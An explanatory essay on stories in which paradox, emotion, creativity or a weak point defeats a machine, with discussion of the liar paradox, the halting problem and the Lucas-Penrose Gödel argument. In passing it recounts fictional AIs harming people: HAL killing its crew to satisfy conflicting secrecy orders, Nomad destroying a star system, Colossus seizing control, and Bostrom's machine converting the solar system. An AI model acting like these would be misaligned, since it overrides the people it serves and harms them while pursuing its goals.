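# Stories in which emotion, creativity or paradox defeats an AI, and the human advantages they suggest

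## The plot devices and the question they raise

Many films, television episodes and stories about artificial intelligence (AI) end with a person defeating a machine that looked unbeatable. Different plots often use the same few methods. The hero confuses the computer with a riddle, love succeeds where weapons failed, a hunch succeeds where calculation failed, or somebody finds the one component on which everything else depends. These endings are tropes, plot devices that recur in many stories and that audiences recognise. All four rest on assumptions about what minds and machines are like, and films seldom argue for those assumptions.

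### Four ways to beat a machine

The paradox device is an ending in which a paradox, a dilemma or an unanswerable question makes a machine break down. In the *Star Trek* episode *I, Mudd* (1967), an android seizes up when a man tells it that he is lying.

In the emotion device, a machine loses because it either lacks feeling or acquires it. The home computer in the film *Electric Dreams* (1984) falls in love with its owner's neighbour, becomes the owner's rival, and destroys itself to leave the couple in peace.

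In the creativity device, a machine loses to a human idea or hunch it could not have foreseen. Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967) is a grim version. A supercomputer torments the last five people alive, then loses four of them to mercy killings it did not expect.

The last device is the weak point, an ending in which one virus, switch or central core disables the whole machine. In *Star Wars: The Phantom Menace* (1999), an entire droid army goes limp when a boy blows up the ship that controls it. Fans have noticed how odd this is. *Destruction Equals Off-Switch*, an entry in TV Tropes, a reader-written catalogue of plot devices, covers a closely related device, in which destroying a control console turns off everything connected to it. The entry points out that a radio stays on the same station when its tuning knob is pulled off.

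Writers mix the devices freely. In *I, Mudd*, the crew wear the androids down with nonsensical play-acting before using the liar paradox, so human silliness and the paradox both contribute to their defeat.

These plots have also changed over time. Verity Stob, the pseudonym of a British programmer who wrote a humorous column for *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, divided the software of film and television into two main periods. Stob (2001), in *The New Adventures of Verity Stob*, called the first the "conundrum era", which ran to about 1975. In stories from this era, heroes disabled a computer by asking it something like the old puzzle about who shaves the barber, and smoke rose from the tape drives. Stob was so used to this convention that when she first saw *2001: A Space Odyssey*, she did not believe that unplugging the computer HAL would be enough and waited until the end for the paradox. In her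 account, the infallible electronic brain became harder to believe in once people began to receive utility bills for £999,999,996.32. She names a *Doctor Who* story with giant maggots in a Welsh coal mine as one of the first in which a television computer survived a riddle (she dates it to 1974, but the BBC broadcast it in 1973).

A few years of what she calls anarchy followed, when heroes briefly defeated the computer through a secret way into the system, as in *WarGames* (1983). Her second period, the virus era, begins in about 1985 with a television show whose name she had forgotten. From then on, the hero infected the enemy computer, program text scrolled quickly up the screen, and the machine once again melted or blew up.

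Stob wrote this joke column from memory and did not count stories, so the dates are rough, but the order of events is still useful. She explains only one change, the absurd bills, by saying that audiences had met real computers and learned how they fail. The same may be true of the virus era, when home computers and the first viruses were spreading, though she does not make that connection. Her scheme also leaves out love and intuition, and those endings do not seem to belong to any one decade.

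### Two kinds of machine

Stories from both of Stob's periods assume the same sort of computer, a rule-following program, which is software that carries out instructions written by people. Her column includes an example from Dick Francis's thriller *Twice Shy*, in which a program predicts the results of horse races. One of its printed lines has the form "if I is less than P, go to line 730, and then set I5 to 40." The last instruction can never run, because the program has already jumped to line 730. A person reading the line would spot the mistake, but the program would keep jumping for as long as anyone ran it, because nothing in it compares what the author wrote with what the author meant.

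Writers of the 1940s to 1970s had this kind of machine in mind, which helps explain their endings. If a machine has only the abilities somebody programmed into it, it can't love unless a programmer gave it that ability, and it has no ideas beyond its programmer's. If two of its instructions conflict, it has no common sense to fall back on. These inferences are plausible, though each has gaps.

Present chatbots are made differently. A large language model is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. The numbers start out random. During training on very large amounts of text, the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage, and a procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly in whatever direction would have made the right word more likely. After an enormous number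 of these adjustments, the network continues text well, and further training turns it into something that answers questions and follows requests. Nobody writes a line specifying what to do when a user is grieving or when a sentence contradicts itself.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains that a video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it, whereas nobody can say precisely why a language model chose one word over another. He borrows a comparison from his colleague Chris Olah, who says these systems are grown more than built. Developers choose the general design, the kind of data and the training procedure, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but they do not design the detailed structure that forms.

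Researchers can see some of that structure. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates something that stands for Texas and from there arrives at Austin. Inside one mid-sized commercial model, Anthropic's team found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, including one for genres of music that express discontent. That feature shows that a network can pick up a concept of feeling that no programmer put there, which a rule-following program could not do, though it does not show that the model feels discontent.

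The distinction is easy to overstate. A neural network also runs on an ordinary computer, and people wrote the instructions that carry out its arithmetic. Those instructions specify how to multiply the numbers but not what the system will output. Developers also surround models with conventional software. An agent, an AI system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, depends on such software to run the commands the model writes and return the results, which the model uses to choose its next step.

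The same ending can therefore be accurate about one kind of machine and wrong about the other. Amodei says that people can trick models past their safeguards in a huge number of ways, and that the only way to discover such a trick is to try it. An author who wanted a real machine to fail on a strange sentence would have more options now than in 1967, though the sentence in *I, Mudd* would not necessarily work.

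### Why the machine has to lose

The needs of drama largely explain why the machine loses so often. A weak opponent creates no suspense, but one as capable as the machine first appears ought to win at once, which would end the story early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines far more capable than people, described how writers get around this problem. Asked about *The Terminator* in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he said a story usually needs humanlike protagonists, a few of them pivotal, who face increasingly hard challenges over a long enough time for complications to develop. So a small team with assorted skills overcomes its quarrels and defeats an apparently invincible machine, which turns out to have one fatal flaw, "probably related to some sort of emotional hang ...".

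Bostrom's point can be extended to the kind of flaw a story needs. Heroes who won by out-calculating the machine would contradict the film's portrayal of its strength. They have to win through a quality to which that strength is irrelevant, and it helps if the audience shares the quality. Few viewers could out-program a supercomputer, but nearly all have loved somebody or made a lucky guess. On this account, heroes would win through love, intuition or a taste for riddles whether or not real machines were vulnerable to them. The weak-point device fits less well because a virus is not something the audience shares, and scripts tend to compensate by having someone brave or cunning deliver it in person.

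The same pressures keep fictional AI on a human scale. A review of Bostrom's book in the online culture magazine PopMatters observed that superintelligence is not inherently dramatic and that films mostly imagine the threat on a human level. It added that even HAL, the closest to what Bostrom has in mind, is fairly easy to beat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why AI stories are more about humans than about machines* notes that films often put AI into robot bodies for dramatic effect. The machine is not always beaten, however, and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) ends with its defence computer in charge of the world.

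Bostrom (2002) had named this distortion the good-story bias years earlier, in *Existential Risks*. If television, films and novels shape our sense of which futures are plausible, he argued, we should expect to overrate the futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. To illustrate, he asked "When was the last time you saw a movie about humankind suddenly going extinct", with no warning and no successor civilisation. Such an event may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, he wrote, but it would not be much fun to watch. He advised giving more credence to dull scenarios and less to exciting ones.

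Earlier, the same paper gives an example of a dull scenario. People ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine has no hang-up for anyone to exploit, and there is no final confrontation.

Bostrom cited no study showing that films have the influence he supposed. He called the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous and warned that biases about personal dangers might not apply to human extinction. If the bias exists, it also does not necessarily favor humans. Popular Science's *Robots Are Strong* blames science fiction for the opposite error, a myth of robotic competence, in which people think they understand robots because they have heard so many stories about fictional ones. A taste for good stories could make audiences overrate both the machine's powers and its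 fatal flaw.

A 2014 article on *Superintelligence* in *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, made a more pointed complaint. It said Hollywood is full of comforting messages that "robotic logic is no match for fuzzy, warm, human irrationality" and that love will overcome a malevolent computer. The article saw no more reason to believe this than to believe that gorillas can defeat poachers by beating their chests. Its complaint is that Hollywood's errors all lean towards the reassuring idea that an ordinary human quality is enough. The gorilla comparison illustrates this complaint but doesn't prove it, because it works only if the machine stands to us roughly as we stand to gorillas, and if the human quality is as useless against the machine as chest-beating is against a rifle.

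### The argument

Spelled out, the complaint is an argument in four steps:

1. Stories show people beating AI by means of some human trait, such as love, creativity or a tolerance for contradiction.
2. Audiences come to believe that AI must lack that trait, and that people will therefore keep the upper hand.
3. Capable AI has the trait, or does not need it in order to win.
4. So the belief is unwarranted.

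Reading and watching the stories is enough to check the first step, which is true of a great many of them but not all. The second step is a factual claim about audiences and the third is one about machines, so thinking about the plots can't settle either.

Step 2 assumes both that people hold the belief and that stories are a cause of it. Examples of the belief are easy to find. *Why Tom Holland Doesn't Feel Threatened By AI* (DeKraker) reports that the actor told a Spanish talk show in June 2026 that creativity is safe from AI because it is about emotions and the human experience. One actor's remark doesn't show how common the view is, and he did not say that he had learned it from films. The second claim has supporters, including Bostrom. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) relays his view that science fiction and pop culture encourage people to picture a superintelligence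 as a particularly clever maths nerd. But the influence could also run the other way, since scriptwriters grow up in the same culture as their audiences and may be putting on screen what everyone already thought.

Even if stories do produce the belief, it could still be true, because people sometimes pick up true beliefs from bad sources. Step 2 can show at most that someone whose only grounds are films has no good grounds, since the defeats in films are scripted rather than observed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* discusses this mistake. Step 3 is needed to show that the belief is mistaken. If step 3 is right, the belief is mistaken even if people didn't get it from films.

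The "or" in step 3 also matters because it covers two different errors. If a machine has the trait, the belief that it lacks the trait is false. If a machine doesn't need the trait, someone who defends human uniqueness may be right that the machine lacks it but wrong to infer that the machine will lose. A chess program, for example, wins without loving the game.

Whether step 3 can be tested also depends on the date. In his 2014 interview, Bostrom said that existing AI was mostly specialised, good at chess or ranking search results but without general intelligence, so step 3 was then a forecast. Researchers can now test much of it on large language models and agents, one trait at a time.

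## The computer destroyed by a paradox

Stories that use the paradox device suggest that people have a tolerance for contradiction that machines lack. A person can hear a sentence that contradicts itself and move on, while the fictional computer destroys itself trying to resolve it. How believable this is depends on what the hero does to the machine, which varies more than the device's reputation suggests. *What Does God Need with a Computer?*, an article on the official *Star Trek* website, treats four of Captain Kirk's victories over computers as uses of the same "logic bomb", the trick of confronting a machine with a fallacious paradox. Only one of the four, his defeat of the android Norman in *I, Mudd*, involves a paradox.

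### Four tricks under one name

A paradox in the strict sense is an argument that leads from seemingly harmless assumptions to a contradiction. Gordon R. Dickson built his story *The Monkey Wrench* (1951) on one. The meteorologist Burke McIntyre lives alone in a weather station in the mountains of Venus, where a new computer, the Brain, makes all the observations. Burke boasts to a visiting lawyer, Cary Harmon, that it can't break down. Any one of its twenty banks can handle an ordinary problem, and a bank given a problem too big for it calls in the idle ones. Burke admits that a sufficiently strange event might occupy all twenty and crowd out the machine's other work, but says nothing would burn out. Cary bets that he can disable it within a minute. He tells it that it must reject the statement he is making, "because all the statements I make are incorrect". All twenty banks start working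 on the problem, and the station begins to get cold.

In *I, Mudd*, a paradox defeats a whole population of androids. As DeCandido (2016) recounts in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*, Kirk's officer Spock notices that most models exist in hundreds of copies but that there is only one Norman, and he guesses that Norman coordinates the rest. Spock disables two of the others by announcing that he loves one and hates the other because they are identical. Kirk and the swindler Harry Mudd then confront Norman. According to TrekCore's *I, Mudd*, Kirk warns him that everything Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd declares, "I'm... lying." Norman reasons aloud that Mudd must then be telling the truth, which is impossible if he always lies, and begs for help because "only humans can explain". Kirk replies with the android's own stock phrase, "I am not programmed to respond in that area."

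In Isaac Asimov's *Liar!* (1941), a robot is defeated by a dilemma, a choice in which every option breaks a rule. The story contains no self-contradictory sentence, and the robot's beliefs are consistent. Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. This robot can read minds, so it knows which truths will hurt people and tells them comforting lies instead, but the lies hurt them too. Susan Calvin, a specialist in robot psychology, makes the robot face the fact that it will injure someone whether it lies, tells the truth or stays silent, and its mind collapses.

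In *The General*, an episode of the British series *The Prisoner*, an unanswerable question destroys a wall-sized computer that can supposedly answer anything. According to Midnight Only's *The Prisoner*, the captor of Number Six, the show's hero, is about to feed the computer a punch card to confirm that another man is disloyal when Number Six says he has a question it can't answer. He types "Why?", and the machine starts to smoke "as if Captain Kirk had got to it", in the words of the blog Joe's Corner. The explosion kills two men. The culture site Pop Heist notes that, by Number Six's account, neither man nor machine can answer the question.

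In his other victories, Kirk proves to a machine that it has violated its own purpose. In *The Return of the Archons*, a computer named Landru has ruled a planet for about 6,000 years for "the good of the Body", meaning its society. When Kirk asks what the good is, Landru names peace, order and tranquility, and adds that it reserves creativity to itself. Reactor's *The Return of the Archons* quotes Spock's reply that the Body needs creativity to be healthy and therefore dies without it. Landru accepts that it is the evil it exists to destroy, cries for help and blows up.

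In *The Changeling*, Nomad is a space probe from Earth whose mission to find new life became mixed up with that of an alien probe for sterilizing soil samples. It now destroys anything imperfect, including the four billion inhabitants of one star system, and spares Kirk only because it mistakes him for its creator, Jackson Roykirk. Kirk gets it to agree that everything in error must be sterilized, without exception. Then he tells it that Roykirk is dead and that it has made three errors by mistaking Kirk for him, failing to notice, and not sterilizing itself for these failures. Nomad destroys itself in space.

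Neither argument contains a paradox, and Nomad's is a syllogism. Whatever is in error must be destroyed, Nomad is in error, and so Nomad must be destroyed. The conclusion conflicts only with Nomad's belief that it is perfect, which Kirk has just given it reason to drop. A program that followed such a rule could behave the same way if it accepted what Kirk told it.

Critics have asked why a paradox should defeat these computers. Torie Atkinson, in Reactor's *The Changeling*, wondered why Nomad does not conclude that Kirk, an imperfect being, is wrong. DeCandido (2015), in an earlier instalment of the *Rewatch*, pointed out that Nomad had already stopped taking Kirk's orders and had judged him as flawed as everybody else. Landru is even more credulous, because it has six thousand years of evidence that the Body can live without creativity and disregards it on a stranger's word. A reader commenting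 on Reactor's recap was struck by how readily these machines accept unfiltered data from almost any source. This gullibility is a more realistic flaw than an inability to handle contradictions, since well-chosen words can also trick present AI systems.

The writers seem to have regarded the tricks as interchangeable. Reactor reports that in the original draft of *The Changeling*, Kirk destroyed the probe by feeding it all the literature in the ship's computer. All four of these episodes first aired in 1967, when television used such endings heavily. According to Nerdist, *The General* aired on 3 November, the same day as *I, Mudd*. Nerdist suspects that a spate of articles about the future of computer intelligence explains the resemblance, though it had not looked for them.

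HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), also becomes dangerous because its instructions conflict. The film leaves its motives unclear, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains them. HAL's general task is to relay information accurately, but special orders require it to hide the true purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. Strictly speaking, the orders don't contradict each other, since they conflict only while someone is aboard to ask questions. HAL decides to kill the crew so that it can obey both, a solution that the people who gave the orders never thought to forbid. The surviving astronaut stops HAL without a riddle, by crawling into its core and pulling out the modules by hand.

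Asimov's robot and HAL represent two possible outcomes of badly written rules. If no action satisfies the rules, the machine gets stuck. If a terrible action satisfies them, a more capable machine is more likely to find it. A viewer who had learned from *Star Trek* that conflicting orders disable computers would be badly prepared for HAL.

### From the liar sentence to everything

Mudd's sentence does lead to a contradiction, but "I am lying" is an awkward form of the paradox because a liar can speak the truth by accident. For instance, someone might say it is Wednesday to mislead a listener, not realizing that it is Wednesday. Philosophers therefore prefer a sentence about falsity, such as the sentence L, which reads "L is false."

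The argument assumes that a sentence is true if and only if its claim holds, and that every sentence is either true or false and never both. Suppose L is true. Then its claim holds, and its claim is that L is false, so L is false. Suppose instead that L is false. That is its claim, so the claim holds and L is true. Either way, L is both true and false, which the second assumption rules out.

The paradoxes in fiction can often be resolved. *Mudd*, a page on a Harvard website by the mathematician Knill (2021), identifies the scene with Norman as the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who declared that all Cretans are liars. If "liars" means people who never speak the truth, his remark can't be true, because he is a Cretan himself. But it can be false, as long as one Cretan has told the truth once. Cary's sentence to the Brain can be false in the same way. The Brain could have inferred that Cary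 had at some time said something correct, and then resumed its work on the weather.

Norman could escape in a similar way, by rejecting the claim its reasoning starts from, Kirk's statement that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie. This is the obvious step, because Kirk's crew have spent hours deceiving the androids. Only Mudd's remark, if we take it to be about itself, produces a true liar paradox.

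Logicians do have a reason to worry about contradictions, the aptly named principle of explosion. In classical logic, the system behind most mathematics, any conclusion at all follows from a contradiction. The proof takes four lines, for any sentences P and Q:

1. P. (One half of the contradiction.)
2. Not P. (The other half.)
3. P or Q. (From line 1, because an "or" sentence needs only one true side.)
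4. Q. (From lines 2 and 3, because one of the two holds and it isn't P.)

Let P be "Mudd is lying" and Q be "the androids must give back the ship". Norman now has a proof that it must give back the ship. It can prove by the same method that it must keep the ship, or that the moon is a cheese. Because it can prove everything, its proofs no longer distinguish true statements from false ones. That would be serious in a machine that acted on whatever it proved, but it wouldn't shut the machine down. The machine would also have to carry out line 3 with some particular Q in mind, and holding both P and not P doesn't require it to do that.

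Some logicians avoid the result by using paraconsistent logics, in which a sentence can be both true and false without everything else following. They reject the step to line 4. If P is both true and false, its truth is enough to make "P or Q" true, so the fact that P is also false gives no support to Q.

### The loop that never ends

Popular accounts of the device often replace the contradiction with an endless loop. Theme Ontology's *liar paradox*, an entry in a catalogue of story themes, describes Kirk as using the paradox to put Norman "in an infinite loop". These are different things. The derivation above takes a few lines and stops. A loop begins only if someone writes a program that treats the derivation as a procedure, so that each answer sets off a search for the next one. In the programming language Python, three lines are enough:

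```
value = True
while True:
    value = not value
```

The program records the liar sentence as true, then switches the value between true and false for as long as it runs. It never reaches an answer, but it also never contains a contradiction, because the sentence has exactly one recorded value at each moment.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Computer scientists now call this the undecidability of the halting problem. The usual modern proof, which resembles the liar paradox, starts by assuming that such a program exists, called Halts. We could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, looping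 for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". When Contrary reads its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong about at least one program, and a version that is always right cannot exist.

The contradiction in this proof rules out a hypothetical program, and no real machine ever runs into it. (Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 uses a related sentence about what can be proved.) Software can still recognise particular loops. The three-line program has only two states, and if a state recurs with nothing else changed, a monitor can conclude that the program will run for ever. Turing ruled out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is possible, and programmers use such tools.

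### Why a real computer survives

A computer can store both "Mudd is lying" and "Mudd is not lying", and neither has any effect until an instruction reads it. Large databases are full of contradictions, such as a patient with two dates of birth, and these usually cause only minor errors, such as sending someone the wrong letter. Explosion is a risk only for software that draws conclusions from its data by classical logic, and its designers can limit which conclusions it draws.

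Early computers could crash on a division by zero. Engineers dealt with undefined results by inventing a value for them. Under the standard that nearly all modern processors follow for arithmetic with decimals, zero divided by zero yields NaN, short for "not a number", and the calculation continues. The standard also makes NaN unequal to itself, so a program that checks whether x equals x gets the answer "no" when x is NaN. This resembles the kind of contradiction that defeats Norman, but programs encounter it constantly and keep running.

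Programs respond similarly to questions they cannot process. According to TV Tropes, any normal computer would have answered Number Six with an error message. The robot in the television series *Lost in Space* (1965) was more realistic than the General, because when it said "does not compute", it simply waited for a more sensible command.

Modern computers limit the danger of loops by not relying on programs to give up the processor voluntarily. A hardware timer interrupts whatever is running many times a second and hands control to the operating system, the software that decides which program runs next. Equipment that nobody watches, such as a space probe, often also has a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine unless the software regularly signals that it is still working.

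Dickson's story is more plausible than the television episodes because the Brain becomes too busy with one problem to do its job, rather than exploding. Real computers fail this way when a single task takes all their capacity. The fault is in the station's design, which could have reserved one of the twenty banks for the heating or limited how long any problem could run. A very large calculation without a paradox could also have left Burke and Cary to freeze.

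A dilemma like the one in *Liar!* is also a design fault with a known remedy. If every option breaks an absolute rule and the program has no instruction for that case, it will probably report an error or do nothing. Programmers often avoid this by replacing absolute rules with penalties. The program then picks the option that does the least harm, or the first one listed if there is a tie. This lets it make a choice, though the choice may still be terrible, as HAL's was.

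As for the smoke, programmers call an input that physically damages a computer a "killer poke". The damage comes from misusing a component, regardless of what the words on the screen mean.

### One sentence, three kinds of software

To a modern operating system, the liar sentence is a short piece of text to store or copy. Somebody who types it as a command gets a message that no such command exists, and would get the same message for "Why?" The three-line program keeps one processor core busy, which warms it a little and may start a fan, but the timer lets everything else keep running. The user can end the program with a keystroke.

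A paradox doesn't disable a theorem prover, a program that searches for or checks formal proofs, even though the program works entirely by logic. If a user gives one the assumption that L is true exactly when L is not true, it derives a contradiction within a few steps and reports that the assumptions are inconsistent. By the principle of explosion, anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the user discards the assumption. Lean, a proof checker popular with mathematicians, rejects any attempt to define L as "not L" in the first place, because it accepts a self-referring definition only if it can verify that unfolding the definition comes to an end. The people who designed these tools knew about the liar paradox and planned for it.

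A large language model needs no more arithmetic to read the liar sentence than to read any other sentence of that length. It has no cell that holds the sentence's truth value, so nothing flips back and forth. It stops answering when it produces an end-of-text marker or reaches a limit set by the operator. Its training text contains many discussions of the liar paradox, so it typically gives a short, competent explanation that names some philosophers.

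The explanation shows that the sentence doesn't disable the model, but it doesn't prove that the model understands the problem. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer can get stuck repeating themselves on a hard puzzle, which uses time and electricity, but a length limit ends the text. The question put to the General, a bare "Why?", is even less trouble, because a chatbot can ask what the question is about, as most people would.

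### People have no agreed answer

Norman states the supposed human advantage when he pleads that only humans can explain. Kirk doesn't explain, and philosophers have no agreed answer that he could have given.

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that if a language obeys classical logic and can describe its own sentences, it can't contain a word that means "true" for all of them. Otherwise the liar sentence could be written in it and would produce a contradiction. His remedy was a stack of languages, in which a sentence can be called true or false only in a language one level above it. This rules out sentences that describe themselves as false. It works well for formal languages, but English has a single word "true", which speakers apply to sentences of every kind without keeping track of levels.

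Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, proposed in 1975 to keep a single word "true" and assign truth values to sentences in stages. "Snow is white" gets its value from the color of snow, "'Snow is white' is true" then gets its value from that sentence, and so on. The value of the liar sentence L depends on itself, so L never gets one and is neither true nor false. This doesn't resolve the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it has no value, then it isn't true, which is what it states, so it seems to be true after all. Graham Priest and some other philosophers hold that the liar is both true and false, and they adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. None of these views has won general agreement.

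People can reliably stop thinking about a paradox. That is useful, and a computer does the equivalent whenever a time limit expires. A person stops because they have seen that they are making no progress, while a timer only counts. But a monitor that detects a repeated state and a theorem prover that reports an inconsistency also do more than count.

People do not always see where a process leads, either. A program of a few lines could take the even numbers from 4 upward, check that each is the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one that isn't. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Mathematicians have not settled the conjecture, so nobody can tell from the code whether the program would run for ever.

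DeCandido finds a different human strength in *I, Mudd*. It is his favourite of the episodes in which Kirk talks a computer to death, because humour is so subjective and ridiculous that he can almost believe it would make the androids short-circuit. The crew bow to each other, dance to silent instruments and golf with an invisible bomb. Tolerance for nonsense differs from tolerance for contradiction, but the mime would fail against a real program for a similar reason. A rule-following program that has no rule about imaginary golf does nothing when it sees some. The joke could harm the androids only if they were compelled to make sense of everything they observed, and an engineer would have to build in that compulsion.

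### The device becomes a joke

Writers stopped believing in the paradox device within a few years of 1967. The *Doctor Who* story with the giant maggots that Verity Stob remembered is *The Green Death* (1973), whose villain is BOSS, a computer that claims to be infallible. When the Doctor tries the liar paradox on it, BOSS pretends to struggle and uses the delay to call security.

Later comedies assumed that the audience knew the trick. In an episode of the British series *Red Dwarf*, one android shuts down another by telling it that silicon heaven, where good machines go, does not exist. The first android is unharmed because he believes he is lying. In the cartoon *Futurama*, the heroine tries a paradox on a murderous robot Santa Claus, who is protected by "paradox-absorbing crumple zones". The joke is that manufacturers would design robots to withstand paradoxes, just as they design cars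 to withstand collisions.

The video game *Portal 2* (2011) plays with the device at greater length. Posters in its ruined laboratory advise employees to defeat a rogue AI by shouting a paradox at it. GLaDOS, the computer that once ran the laboratory, tries this on Wheatley, the machine that has replaced her. She tells him "This sentence is false", and gets through it herself by trying not to think about it. Some simple robots nearby spark and collapse, but Wheatley answers "true", finds the question easy and carries on because he is too stupid to notice the problem.

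## Gödel's theorem as an argument that minds outdo machines

Norman's belief that only humans can explain a paradox resembles a serious position in philosophy. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that for every machine there is a sentence that it can't prove but that a person can see is true, and that minds are therefore not machines. He relied on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. Mathematicians accept the theorem, but most logicians and philosophers reject Lucas's inference from it to minds, though they disagree about where it fails.

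### A sentence about its own proof

A formal system consists of a precise language, starting assumptions called axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The rules must be definite enough for a computer to check a proof line by line. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. According to Gödel's theorem, for every consistent formal system with enough axioms to add and multiply whole numbers, there is a true sentence about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

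Gödel built the sentence by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose 1 stands for the symbol "0" and 2 stands for "=". The formula "0 = 0" then becomes the series 1, 2, 1, which we can turn into a single number by using its members as powers of the first three primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 gives the formula back. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a code number too, and checking a proof becomes a calculation. The system can therefore express "the formula with code n has no proof" as a statement about numbers.

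A sentence can't include its own code, because writing the number out would lengthen the sentence and change the code. Gödel instead had the sentence describe itself. If the formula "putting the number x into the formula with code x produces a sentence that has no proof" has code f, then replacing x with f gives the sentence "putting the number f into the formula with code f produces a sentence that has no proof", usually called G. Putting f into the formula with code f produces G itself, so G is true exactly when G has no proof.

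If the system could prove G, that proof would have a code, and the system could confirm by calculation that the code belongs to a proof of G. It would then have proved both G and its negation, which is that G has a proof, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and so G is true. G resembles the liar sentence with "unprovable" in place of "false", but it leads to no contradiction because a sentence can be true without having a proof.

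This reasoning can also be formalized within the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. Hence no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Much of the argument over Lucas depends on this theorem.

### Lucas's argument

The case that Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, put forward has three premises and a conclusion:

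1. A machine is a concrete version of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it can't produce as true.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Lucas supported the claim about formal systems by pointing out that a machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. If we wrote the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, a record of the machine's work would be a formal proof. He also considered a machine that makes some choices at random, for instance by counting decaying radium atoms. It would have the same limit, because it would "prove" falsehoods unless it chose only between steps that the rules allow.

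An obvious response is to add G to the machine's axioms. This produces a different machine with a new sentence that it can't prove. A programmer could make the machine keep adding such sentences forever, but the instruction to do so would be one more rule, and the enlarged system would have an unprovable sentence too. Lucas described the contest as a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, proposes a particular machine, and Lucas names something it can't do. If the mechanist changes the machine, Lucas looks for something the new one can't do.

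In a 1990 lecture looking back on the debate, Lucas (2003, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*) said he had claimed only that a mind is "one respect better and therefore different", not that minds were better overall.

### Penrose's two versions

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, this version was close to Lucas's but used Turing's halting theorem. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a new argument that does not require anyone to propose a particular machine.

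Penrose argued that no formal system captures human mathematical reasoning. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of mine. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. If I add to F the assumption that I am F, the larger system, F′, is sound as well. A sound system is consistent, so I can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence. But F′ contains all my reasoning, including the reasoning I just used, so F′ can prove it, which is a contradiction.

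He then inferred that understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce, and he looked for them in quantum effects inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes in cells. Critics replied that the brain is too warm, and its proteins too floppy, for such effects to easily influence nerve signals. The philosopher David Chalmers asked why quantum processes should explain consciousness any better than computation does. Most of the support for the proposed physics comes from the argument about F.

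### A machine that makes mistakes

Turing (1950) answered a simpler form of the argument eleven years before Lucas published his. He granted that any digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but wrote that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often to take much pride in a machine's failure, and that catching out one machine is a "petty triumph" because another machine might answer the same question correctly. Lucas admitted that the question on which the machine fails is "rather niggling, even trivial", but replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, and one difference is enough to show that they are not.

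Turing had made a stronger point in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He added that the theorems do not establish how intelligent a machine might be if it is not expected to be infallible. His 1950 paper explains how a computer could make mistakes without malfunctioning. For example, it might follow its program perfectly and do nothing but type the false statement "0 = 1".

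The theorem covers only consistent systems, so it doesn't stop a machine that sometimes asserts falsehoods from asserting its own G. Lucas answered that a machine which makes mistakes and corrects them is still subject to the theorem, and that only a fundamentally inconsistent machine escapes it. He argued that such a machine would be a poor model of a mind because, by the principle of explosion, it would assert anything. People contradict themselves too, but they withdraw one of the claims when they notice.

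This reply works against a machine that asserts everything it can derive in classical logic. Few programs do that, and a large language model does not. It can tell two users contradictory things while its arithmetic runs without a fault, and it does not go on to assert every sentence in the language. Lucas also argued that a program's behaviour is fully determined whether we describe the processor's operations or what appears on the screen. That is true, but a fully determined program can still print contradictions. A defender of Lucas could apply the argument instead to the machine's settled judgements, after it has corrected its errors. The dispute would then be about whether those judgements form a consistent formal system.

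### Whether a person can see that G is true

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's reasoning establishes only a conditional, "if the system is consistent, then G". The machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent.

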